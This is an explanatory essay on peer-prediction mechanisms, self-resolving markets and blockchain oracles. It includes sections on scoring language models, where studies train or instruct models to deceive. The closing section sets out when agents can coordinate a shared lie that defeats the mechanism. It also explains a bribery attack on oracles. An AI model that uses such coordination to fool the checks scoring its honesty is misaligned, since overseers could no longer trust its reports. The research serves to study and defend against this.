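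Paying for agreement would fail here because even a dissatisfied diner thinks another diner is probably satisfied. With the Brier rule, honesty is an equilibrium. If the others are honest, a satisfied diner earns 0.530 on average by telling the truth and 0.524 by lying, and a dissatisfied diner earns 0.509 by telling the truth and 0.503 by lying. These incentives are weak, since lying reduces a diner's average earnings by only about 0.006. Everyone always reporting "satisfied" is also an equilibrium, and it earns each diner 0.715, compared with an average of 0.521 when everyone is honest.

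### An example in which truth only ties

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use peer scoring to discipline AI agents, though their example would work equally well with people. Two agents each have type H or L and know only their own type. Half the time both are H. Otherwise exactly one is L, and it is equally likely to be either agent. The designer wants both agents to take a "high" action when both are H and a "low" action otherwise, but each agent always prefers the high action. Payments cancel out this preference and make disobeying the designer's instructions prohibitively costly, so only the score matters to the agents when they choose what to report.

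An H agent believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain that the other is H. The designer therefore treats a report of H as the forecast (2/3, 1/3) and a report of L as the forecast (1, 0). The squared probabilities in the first forecast add up to 5/9. Reporting H pays 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other agent reports H, and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if the other reports L. The same rule gives the scores for reporting L.

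| Own report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is truthful, an H agent earns (2/3 × 7/9) + (1/3 × 1/9) = 5/9 by telling the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by reporting L. An L agent earns 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by reporting H. Each type loses 2/9 by lying, so truth is an equilibrium. Since an agent is H three-quarters of the time, each agent earns (3/4 × 5/9) + (1/4 × 1) = 2/3 on average in this equilibrium.

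Bergemann and colleagues do not discuss the other equilibria of this game. A calculation not in their paper shows that at least two are uninformative.

In one of them, agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L, whatever their types. Neither gains by switching, since agent 1 would earn −1 instead of 1/9 and agent 2 would earn 7/9 instead of 1. Agent 2 earns more than it would if both reported truthfully.

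In the other equilibrium, both agents ignore their types and report H with probability 5/6. Against such a partner, reporting H earns (5/6 × 7/9) + (1/6 × 1/9) = 2/3, and reporting L earns 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3, so neither agent can gain by deviating.

| Equilibrium | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Designer gets the right actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 2/3 | 2/3 | always |
| Agent 1 always H, agent 2 always L | 1/9 | 1 | half the time |
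| Both report H with probability 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | half the time |

The truthful equilibrium therefore pays the same as one in which the reports give the designer no information. Bergemann and colleagues multiply the scores by a large number when they need to outweigh an agent's other motives, but this raises the pay in both equilibria equally and so does not break the tie. Truth does have an advantage in stability, though not in pay, because an agent who expects truthful reports would lose by lying, whereas an agent who expects random reports has no reason to randomise in exactly the right proportions.

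### Making truth pay best when the designer knows the prior

Kong and colleagues show how a designer can make truth the best-paid equilibrium when there are two possible signals. They call such an equilibrium "focal", meaning only that it pays the most. They assume that seeing a signal makes a person think others are more likely to have seen it too. Bergemann and colleagues' example breaks this assumption, because learning that you are an H lowers the chance that the other agent is also an H from 75% to 67%.

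Under this assumption, peer prediction with a strictly proper rule has between seven and nine equilibria, and in each of them everyone uses the same strategy. The restaurant game has seven: truth, two in which everyone always gives the same answer, and four that involve randomising. In one of these four, satisfied diners tell the truth and dissatisfied ones claim to be satisfied about 6% of the time. With the Brier rule, this equilibrium pays 0.532 on average, which is also more than truth pays.

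Kong and colleagues deal with the randomised equilibria by choosing a different scoring rule. For the restaurant, one of their formulas pays 0.68 when two diners match on "satisfied", 1 when they match on "dissatisfied", and nothing when they differ. The rarer answer has to pay more, or dissatisfied diners would report "satisfied" instead. Truthful reporting now pays slightly more than any of the four randomised equilibria. But if both diners always report "dissatisfied", each earns 1, the maximum.

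To fix this, the designer fines a diner whenever all the other diners give the same answer. Diners cannot affect their own fines, so their best responses and the equilibria stay the same, and only the pay in each equilibrium changes. If everyone always gives the same answer, everyone always pays the fine, but honest diners seldom pay it if there are enough of them. With 19 diners, the chance that the other 18 all had the same experience is about 0.2%. The table shows the average pay per diner, calculated from these payments. The last column includes a fine of 0.60.

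| Equilibrium | Brier rule | New payments | New payments and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.521 | 0.4277 | 0.4266 |
| Always "satisfied" | 0.715 | 0.681 | 0.081 |
| Always "dissatisfied" | 0.358 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Best of the other four | 0.532 | 0.4265 | below 0.4265 |

Truth pays the most, but only slightly. Diners would be unlikely to notice a difference in the fourth decimal place, let alone choose an equilibrium because of it. More diners would make the fine rarer for honest people, but truth would still pay only about 0.001 more than the best randomised equilibrium.

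The method also needs a minimum number of people, which Kong and colleagues calculate can be as high as 30 if the restaurant satisfies between 50% and 90% of its diners. They note that with only two people, no payments can make truth pay best. The designer must know the prior, and the two signals must not be equally common. If they were, swapping "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" could leave the pattern of reports unchanged, and no payments could then reward truth more than the swap.

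### Why relabelling survives when the designer doesn't know the prior

A designer often has little idea how common each answer should be. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, in this case, no mechanism can guarantee that truth pays strictly more than every relabelling equilibrium.

Suppose a mirror-image restaurant leaves between 40% and 80% of its diners *dissatisfied*. If diners at the original restaurant are honest and those at the mirror-image one swap the two words, both groups send each report at the same rate, and the diners in each expect the same reports from one another. A designer who doesn't know which restaurant is which must therefore pay both groups the same average amount, a. By the same reasoning, honest diners at the mirror-image restaurant must earn the same average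 amount, b, as diners who swap the words at the original one.

At the original restaurant, honest reporting earns a and swapping earns b. At the mirror-image restaurant, these payments are reversed. Honest reporting therefore can't earn more at both, since a would have to be both larger and smaller than b.

The argument extends to longer scales. On a six-grade scale, one code shifts every grade by one place, with the last grade becoming the first. If truth always paid more than this code, shifting the prior by one place would always lower what honest people earn. Six shifts would restore the original prior, so honest people would have to earn less than before under the same prior, which is impossible.

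Kong and Schoenebeck also design a mechanism that comes close to making truth the best-paid equilibrium. Each person gives an answer and forecasts the others' answers, an idea from Dražen Prelec's 2004 Bayesian truth serum. Each person earns a reward for agreeing with others, but the group as a whole earns one for disagreement, so people who all give the same answer lose the group reward. Under some conditions on the prior, truth pays exactly as much as every relabelling equilibrium and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

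Like Kamble and colleagues, Kong and Schoenebeck doubt that people would coordinate on a relabelling. The argument that truth is a natural reference report is useful again here, because the payments can make it unprofitable to ignore the question but cannot determine which word stands for which experience. People have to settle that some other way, and the ordinary meanings of the words are the obvious candidate.

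### Comparing answers across tasks

When people answer many similar questions, the designer can learn how often they would agree by chance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that use this. One, correlated agreement, rewards two people when their answers to the same question agree and penalises them when one person's answer to that question agrees with the other's answer to a different question.

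Suppose Yan's analysts assess many unrelated products. If they are honest, their reports match with probability 2/3 on the same product and 1/2 on different products, so their average score is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If both always report "high", their reports always match, whether the products are the same or different, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

| Strategy used by both analysts | Pay for agreement alone | Score for correlated agreement |
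|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Always report high | 1 | 0 |
| Always report the opposite | 2/3 | 1/6 |

This reverses the ranking that caused the problem with Yan's analysts, although reporting the opposite of one's signal still ties with truth. The guarantee assumes that the tasks are independent and similar, and that an analyst's answer depends only on the signal they received. Analysts who based their reports on something else about the products could do better. Suppose half the products have names in the first half of the alphabet, and both analysts report "high" for exactly those. They would always agree on the same product and agree half the time on different ones. Their score would be 1/2, three times the score for truthful reporting. They could do this without knowing anything about demand, provided they found such a rule.

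### Measuring how much a report helps someone else

Differential peer prediction, which Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu developed, needs only one question but three roles, an expert, a target and a source. The expert first predicts the target's report, then sees the source's report and predicts again. The source's pay is the amount by which its report improves the expert's prediction, measured with the logarithmic scoring rule. The expert's pay also comes from a proper scoring rule, so the expert has a reason to predict honestly.

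With Yan's probabilities, the expert at first thinks the target is equally likely to report "high" or "low". After an honest source reports "high", the expert raises the probability of "high" to 2/3. The source earns log(4/3), or about 0.29, if the target does report "high", and log(2/3), or about −0.41, if not. An honest source therefore earns about 0.06 on average, while a source who lied when the others were honest would lose about 0.17 on average. If the target always said "high" and the expert knew it, no report could improve the prediction, so the source would earn nothing.

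When everyone shares the same prior, no equilibrium pays an agent more than the truthful one. A relabelling equilibrium can pay as much if the expert knows how the labels were changed. Unlike the original form of peer prediction, the method doesn't need the designer to know the prior, because the expert supplies the probabilities.

### Average scores and other incentives

All these guarantees concern average scores, but people may care about something else. Zhang and colleagues give the example of students who care about their letter grade and not the exact score behind it. They also examine the peer truth serum, which pays 1 divided by how common the answer is when two reports match, so agreeing on a rare answer pays more.

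Suppose 20% of goods look faulty to an inspector, and a colleague agrees with that judgement 60% of the time. A match on "faulty" pays 5 and a match on "sound" pays 1.25. An honest inspector earns 1.5 on average, while one who always reports "faulty" earns 1. But the honest inspector gets the top score of 5 on only 12% of goods, while the other inspector gets it on 20%. If the employer gave a bonus only for top scores, always reporting "faulty" would pay better.

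Zhang and colleagues show that a designer can avoid this by turning the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that everyone who wants the prize also wants the highest average score. But luck then plays a larger part in pay, which makes it harder to tell careful work from careless work.

### People paid by peer scoring did not settle on truth

Miller and colleagues had argued that people would probably choose the truthful equilibrium anyway, because they could not communicate much or had ethical reasons to be honest. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* with about 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

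The workers played children who visit a house on Halloween. There were two equally likely kinds of house. One gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly received one sweet from the same house, and a clown then asked what it was. The clown paid each child according to their own claim and the other children's claims. Workers had to pass a quiz on the rules, and then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each worker received a $1 fee plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

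Gao and colleagues tested four peer-scoring schemes. In two, each player's pay depended on one randomly chosen partner. In the other two, it depended on all three partners, which let the researchers stop rewarding unanimous claims. For comparison, a fifth group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round.

| Scheme | Truth pays, on average | Unanimous false or empty claims pay | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in truth |
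|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% with fixed claims, about 11% with random ones | none |
| Unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

In the first scheme, only 8% of groups began in the M&M's equilibrium, but nearly half ended there. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to it. They didn't need to discuss it, because the payment table pointed everyone to the same answer.

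The second scheme was meant to make coordination harder by giving players no financial reason to prefer one sweet over another. About 32% of players started out truthful, twice as many as in the first scheme. But 55% of the sweets were gummy bears, so honest claims made gummy bears look like the popular answer. Nearly all the truthful players who changed strategy switched to claiming gummy bears, and several said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. Honest reporting in the early rounds thus helped players find an uninformative answer to agree on.

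The other two schemes largely prevented players from making unanimous claims, but did not make them honest. Only 20% of players in the third scheme and 16% in the fourth were truthful throughout. The fourth scheme comes closest to testing whether higher pay leads people to tell the truth, since truth paid more than three times as much as unanimity. Yet players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they would have earned if everyone had been honest. A group could do well without reaching any equilibrium. For instance, if three players claimed M&M's and one claimed gummy bears, the three earned $1.50 each and the other earned $0.10.

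By contrast, two-thirds of the players who received flat pay were truthful in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest that truth was the easiest thing to report when nothing else paid more, and that peer scoring encouraged people to look for alternatives. However, the flat-pay players also had no partners and saw nobody else's claims, so some of the difference may have come from playing in a group.

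The experiment is strong evidence that truth is not automatically focal under peer scoring, but its conditions made truthful reporting less likely. The instructions told workers that they could claim either sweet and that nobody could check, and they avoided words such as "lying". Playing 20 rounds with the same partners also let groups learn each other's habits. Kong and colleagues add that a real survey would encourage people to be truthful, while these players heard only about the payoffs. They also point out that reporting a sweet takes no effort. Flat pay might do much worse when finding the answer is hard work, which is when designers most want peer scoring.

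Some evidence points the other way. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when they received incentives based on the Bayesian truth serum. The additional admissions probably reflect more honesty, but nobody could check the answers.

### Peer scoring of language models

Peer scores can affect a language model even if it has no information about them. Developers can train it to give answers like those that scored well, or use the scores to decide which answers to trust. To choose among equilibria, however, the model would have to account for how other models will answer and what each answer will earn. Bergemann and colleagues say it is still unknown whether current AI agents have such sophisticated beliefs about each other.

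*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts Schoenebeck and Yu's method. Several models answer a question, and each answer's score depends on how much it helps a separate expert model predict the other answers, including their reasoning. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, and the training used no labels showing which answers were correct.

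Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model answered the same questions, one with instructions to deceive, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to weak experts relying more on the answer they have just seen, because they can't work it out themselves. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

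The results also depended on how many models were deceptive. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. Even then, a copy that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same would generally have raised its own score. Their deception was therefore not an equilibrium in that setting, perhaps because the copies were instructed to deceive but had no shared lie to tell.

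The expert may also protect against relabelling by tying reports to their usual meanings, much as a few trusted reports would in Kamble and colleagues' mechanism. The theory leaves this out because it assumes the expert can interpret whatever code the others are using, but in practice the expert is a model trained on ordinary text and would probably misread answers in which "yes" meant "no".

These results don't show that models chose honesty because they expected higher scores. In most of the tests, the researchers told the models to be honest or deceptive, or had trained them to deceive. One test found similar results with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, but that model wasn't responding to the peer scores either. During the recovery training, an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

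In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge whether another model's answers were correct. The scoring rule compares each pair of judges on two separate batches of tasks. For each batch, it multiplies the number of times both label an answer "correct" by the number of times both label one "incorrect", then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The pair's score is the product of the two batch results.

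Suppose that each batch contains four tasks, and two judges agree on all of them, saying "correct" twice and "incorrect" twice. Each batch gives 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the score is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge says "correct" every time, each batch gives zero. If one judge reverses all its answers, each batch gives −4, and the score is still 16. Under the method's assumptions, truth is a best response to anything the other judges do, but so is consistently saying the opposite. A judge that reverses its answers alone keeps the same score, so it doesn't need to predict which meanings the others are using. Something other than the score must therefore ensure that judges use "correct" to mean correct.

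In the experiment, an algorithm adjusted each judge's answer probabilities over ten rounds to raise that judge's score. The judges' majority vote then chose the right answer on 87.0% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On the broader MMLU test, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions with four options each, the method raised accuracy from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

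Chen and colleagues' convergence result assumes that the judges begin close to truthful answers and stay there while the algorithm adjusts them, so it does not show which equilibrium agents would choose from scratch. Because the algorithm did the optimising, the experiment shows that the score can improve models that start out roughly honest, but it provides little evidence about models that have a reason to lie.

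The method also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent once the correct answer is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the judges separately, but models that learned from the same text may make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. In the 2026 paper *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu blames shared training data for the serum's poor results with language models. Four models judged 871 code review items, and every version of the serum chose the right answer less often than a simple majority vote, by about one percentage point. The serum did reduce calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32%.

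Liu says that the models were not strategic agents. The test used the serum to combine their answers without rewarding them, so the serum's loss to majority vote is evidence against using it to pool models' opinions. The test could not show whether the serum would make a self-interested model more honest.

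## Does truth survive when early reports are paid by later ones?

A prediction market normally pays forecasters once the outcome is known. It can't do this for a question that nobody will ever settle, such as whether a past policy caused a fall in crime. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring early forecasts against a later one instead.

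Paying early reports according to later ones looks risky because, when the two inspectors reported in order, the second copied the first, who could therefore report anything. In the proposed market, each later forecaster knows something the earlier ones did not, and so has a reason to change the forecast instead of copying it.

### How the market runs

The question has a yes-or-no answer, and the designer publishes a starting forecast, such as a 50% chance of "yes". The market then works as follows:

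1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast, adds some private information and announces a new forecast. Nobody takes part twice.
2. After each forecast, the market stops with a small fixed probability, α.
3. When it stops, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone before them receives a score based on the final forecast.

If the final forecast gives "yes" a probability of r, a forecaster who moved the forecast from q′ to q scores

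r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the real outcome. It rewards people only for improving on the previous forecast.

Suppose each forecaster privately sees a clue that is right two-thirds of the time. A "yes" clue doubles the odds of "yes", and a "no" clue halves them. A score of 1 is worth $100, the flat fee is $5 and k is 3. In this run, everyone is honest and the market happens to stop after six forecasts.

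| Forecaster | Clue | Forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 67% | $14.91 |
| 2 | yes | 80% | $4.37 |
| 3 | no | 67% | −$4.37 |
| 4 | yes | 80% | $5 |
| 5 | yes | 89% | $5 |
| 6 | no | 80% | $5 |

The third forecaster was honest and still lost money because later clues pointed the other way. But honesty pays on average, and a forecaster who finds the forecast at 50% and reports honestly can expect to earn $5.66. The designer's costs are also limited. The third forecaster undid the second one's change, so their scores cancel out, and with a starting forecast of 50%, the scores can never add up to more than about $69.

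### Why the last forecast sets the score

A forecaster earns the most by announcing what she expects the final forecast to be on average. If she thinks "yes" has a 67% chance and that later forecasters will believe her, she expects the final forecast to average 67% too, because she can't predict which way later clues will move it. The final forecast is the best available stand-in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the whole history.

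But an early forecaster can also influence the forecast that determines her score. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast starts at 50% and the first forecaster's information leads her to believe the probability is either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster's information can change the odds by only 1%. Suppose the first forecaster believes 49% and the second one's forecast determines her score. At $100 a point, she earns almost nothing if she is honest. If she announces 99%, the second forecaster believes her and also announces about 99%, so the first earns about $64.

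Later information removes this temptation. If the final forecaster had learned the answer, the same lie would lose $166 on average. The number of later forecasters needed to correct a lie depends mostly on how much each one knows. If the true answer is "no", about 20 people whose clues are right two-thirds of the time would typically bring a false 99% back to 50%. It would take about 92,000 people as poorly informed as the second forecaster in the example to do the same.

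The last k forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people come after them to correct a misleading report. The market ends at random, so forecasters don't know whether they are among the last k. A designer who wants the market to last for 50 forecasts on average sets α, the chance that it ends after each forecast, at 2%. If k is 10, each forecaster has an 82% chance of receiving a score, and so has a reason to be honest. The designer could instead put trusted people in the last k places, if enough were available.

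### What forecasters must believe

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when k is large enough. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities, reasons correctly and cares only about average pay, and that all of this is common knowledge. Different clues must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw. The clues must also be independent once the answer is known. If many forecasters had read the same mistaken article, for instance, the final forecast could assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

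In this equilibrium, each forecaster believes that everyone before her was honest and that everyone after her will be. She even believes a surprising forecast if some clue could have led an honest person to make it. The final forecast is therefore a natural reference report only for people who already expect the strangers after them to be honest. The proof shows that honesty is the best response to this expectation, but doesn't explain where the expectation comes from.

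Other expectations support other equilibria. If everyone always announces 99%, nobody gains by announcing anything else. The first forecaster earns about $64 for moving the forecast from 50%, and every other scored forecaster earns nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't eliminate such uninformative equilibria, but point out that honesty pays more for everyone except possibly the first forecaster. This improves on paying for agreement, where Yan's analysts earned most by ignoring their signals. But someone who tried to be honest while the others weren't would still lose money.

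In a relabelling equilibrium, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", and every forecaster after the first earns exactly as much as under honest reporting. Srinivasan and colleagues call coordination on this code "exceedingly unlikely" and mention it only for completeness. The order of play supports their view, because if a forecaster used the code without an agreement, the next person would take her forecast literally.

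A stranger equilibrium arises if the designer scores each forecast against the one a fixed, even number of places later. Forecasters can then alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each forecast reverses the previous one but matches the one it is scored against, which makes every score infinite. Even alternating between 1% and 99% would pay $450 per forecast. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast removes this opportunity, because half of the forecasters would have reported the opposite extreme and nobody would know which half.

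### Could someone push the forecast for outside gain?

A simpler self-resolving market would pay traders according to its own price at a set time. A company that wanted investors to see a high price could buy heavily just before that time. Other traders would have little reason to push the price back, since the market would never pay out based on a real outcome.

The random ending makes this kind of manipulation harder to time. If 5 of 100 forecasters work for the company and each of the 100 is equally likely to come last, the company controls the final forecast 5% of the time. Honest forecasters also earn money by correcting a false forecast, as long as they expect the final forecast to be honest.

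The company can still have some influence. If one of its forecasters sees a "no" clue and reports as if it were a "yes", later forecasters believe the report, and the final odds are four times as high as they should be. At a forecast of 50%, this lie costs the forecaster about $23 on average when the final forecaster is well informed. A company with more than that at stake might pay, and could do so repeatedly if it could enter under several names. The design therefore protects well against small outside interests and a few manipulators, but not against a group that makes up much of the market. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested it on people, and call such tests the most important next step.

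### Keeping a report out of its own evaluation

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) addresses people's influence over their own scores. It considers people or AI agents who sell advice, such as a plan for moving a company's software to a new system. Their advice should affect the company's decision but not the evidence that determines their pay. If a single language model read the plans, chose one, judged the result and set the payments, a persuasive plan could affect both.

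Della Penna proposes separating these steps and calls this settlement factorization. The company can use all the advice to choose a plan. It then pays each adviser according to evidence that the adviser's own report could not affect, such as hidden tests, later audits or judgements based on other people's reports.

Some influence may remain. Let ε be the largest change in the probability of any evaluation that an adviser's report can cause, and L the amount by which pay can vary with the evaluation. If honesty would pay at least γ more than any lie under a perfect separation, and the adviser could gain at most D from steering the decision, honesty remains best when

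γ > D + 2Lε.

Half of the last term comes from manipulating one's own evaluation and half from telling a biased evaluator what it favours. If γ is $20, D is $10 and L is $100, the designer must keep ε below 5%. Paying ten times as much raises γ to $200 and L to $1,000, which raises the limit to 9.5%, but no increase in pay can raise it to 10%. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it also increases the gain from manipulating the evaluation.

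Della Penna also proves, for a standard case with overlapping information, that the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as more people are scored on a shared record. The reward similarly falls in the self-resolving market, where an honest forecaster expects to earn $5.66 at a forecast of 50% but only $1.27 at 94%. Scoring each person against a label built without their own report can keep the reward steady.

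If two inspectors report in order, separation would stop the first from influencing the report that determines his pay. It would add nothing if they report at the same time, because neither can then influence the report that determines his pay. They can still both report the same lie. Della Penna lists collusion as an unsolved problem.

### Systems that pay people to vote with the majority

Some working systems rely directly on truth being focal. Programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, can hold bets but have no access to the results, so an oracle supplies them. In SchellingCoin, an oracle named after Schelling's theory, people vote on a fact and earn a reward if they vote with the majority. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, says the security of such systems depends on the new and untested assumption that people will be honest just because they expect others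 to be.

Later systems added more stages. Kleros, an online arbitration service, draws jurors from people who have deposited its token. Jurors in the minority lose part of their deposit to those in the majority, and a losing party can appeal to a larger jury.

UMA is an oracle that settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, commonly about $750, and anyone has two hours to challenge it, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*. Holders of UMA's token vote only after two challenges, over about two days. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so they can't simply copy one another. Each token counts as one vote, and voters in the minority can lose some of their tokens.

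Most answers proposed in UMA never reach a vote, but anyone who proposes or challenges one still needs to predict how token holders would vote. In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, the last stage tests the truth because the buyer wants the good only if it is valuable enough. UMA's voters have no direct stake in the truth, so the whole procedure depends on how they expect each other to vote.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

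Buterin describes an attack on these expectations found by Andrew Miller, a computer scientist. Suppose the correct vote is 0, and voters earn P for voting with the majority. An attacker makes a binding promise to everyone who votes 1 to pay them P plus a small extra amount, ε, but only if the majority votes 0.

| A voter's choice | Majority votes 0 | Majority votes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote 0 | P | 0 |
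| Vote 1 without the bribe | 0 | P |
| Vote 1 with the bribe | P + ε | P |

With the bribe, voting 1 pays more whichever side wins, so voters have a reason to do it even if they expect the attack to fail. If everyone follows this reasoning, the majority votes 1 and the attacker pays nothing.

A seller could instead promise $1.01 to an inspector who reports grade 6 when the other inspector doesn't. Reporting grade 6 would then earn $1 if the other also reported it and $1.01 otherwise, while the truth would earn $1 only if the other reported it too. Both would report grade 6, and the seller would owe nothing. The seller's bonus in the earlier examples rewarded inspectors who agreed on a lie, so truth still had the advantage of being easier to predict. This bribe removes that advantage because it compensates an inspector who lies alone.

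The table leaves out the possibility that one vote decides the result. Suppose 50 of 99 voters choose 0, the truthful answer, and 49 choose 1. If one of the 50 switched, the majority would change and that voter would still earn P, so nobody gains by switching. The truthful answer wins in this equilibrium, and the attacker owes 49 bribes. But the equilibrium requires an exact split between voters who can't see each other's votes. Buterin considers a related defence in which everyone randomises, voting for the truth 60% of the time, and finds that each voter would do better by always taking the bribe.

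Another defence lets the next round of voters decide whom to reward for the current round, with the aim of forcing an attacker to corrupt every later round too. But an attacker can get around this by paying for one distant round, because voters in the round before it then expect to earn more by cooperating, and so do voters in each earlier round. Large deposits are a simpler defence. If voters in the minority of a close vote lose a deposit of 100 times the reward, the bribe has to cover that loss. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but fewer attackers could credibly promise to pay.

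UMA is also protected because it pays voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people stopped trusting the oracle. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls this a reasonable defence and suggests that even the basic game may resist bribes better than Buterin's analysis implies. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's mining system has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic.

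### The vote on Strategy's bitcoin sale

In June 2026, UMA's voters had to settle a Polymarket bet on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), which holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June, the company reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, according to The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026).

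Trading on the bet had exceeded $60 million. Two proposals to settle it as "No" were challenged, so it went to a vote, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Some traders argued that only the date of the sale mattered. Polymarket could not overrule the vote, but it published a notice saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count. "No" won with 98.6% of the voting power, according to MEXC's *Polymarket upholds ‘No’ ruling in disputed Strategy Bitcoin sale market* (2026). Two traders sued Polymarket in July, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

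This was mainly a dispute about an ambiguous question. The company's filing was public before the vote, and otherwise identical bets with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December settled as "Yes" without a challenge. Token holders who defended the result on the chat service Discord argued that the announcement had come too late (Protos, *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, 2026), which didn't require them to pretend that the sale had never happened.

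But the near-unanimous vote doesn't show that nearly all voters found "No" the better reading. Voters could assume that the others had probably read Polymarket's notice, and one who privately favoured "Yes" but expected the rest to follow the notice would have done better to vote "No". Traders also seem to have expected "No" to win. During the dispute, when the filing was already public, a share that would pay $1 if "Yes" won cost only 12 cents.

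Concentrated voting power may have contributed, but the available reports don't show that it decided this vote. The Defiant reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) also reports that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. Voters with money on the result have the same kind of outside interest as an inspector who takes a bonus from the seller.

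A 2025 bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States shows concentrated power more clearly. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, the bet settled as "Yes" after one large token holder cast a substantial number of "Yes" votes, although the two countries had not reached an agreement. A voter with that many tokens doesn't need to predict the majority, and smaller voters who want to avoid a penalty may do best to vote the way they expect that voter to, instead of reporting the truth.

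## When can agents still reach a coordinated deception?

An inspector does best to tell the truth when q/(1 − q) > (1 + g)/K, where q is her confidence that her colleague will be honest, K is the number of equally likely lies, and g is the bonus for a matched lie divided by the fee. With five equally likely lies and a bonus equal to the fee, she does best to tell the truth if she is at least 29% confident that her colleague will. Five conditions can undermine the advantage of telling the truth even if the mechanism's rules stay the same.

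| Condition | Effect on the inspector's calculation |
|---|---|
| The agents can talk beforehand | Lowers q and cuts K to 1 |
| The same agents meet repeatedly | Moves q towards the partner's past behaviour and cuts K |
| One lie stands out or pays clearly more | Cuts K, raises g and so lowers q |
| Only a few agents need to agree | Each recruit lowers q by more |
| The agents reason alike | Cuts K |

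### When agents can talk first

Suppose one inspector suggests to the other that they call every good a 6. This singles out one lie, so K falls to 1. The suggestion is also believable, because an inspector who meant to tell the truth would only lose the fee by persuading his colleague to lie. If the bonus equals the fee, she does better to lie once she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he means it. The agreement needs no enforcement, because an inspector who breaks it alone loses both the fee and the bonus.

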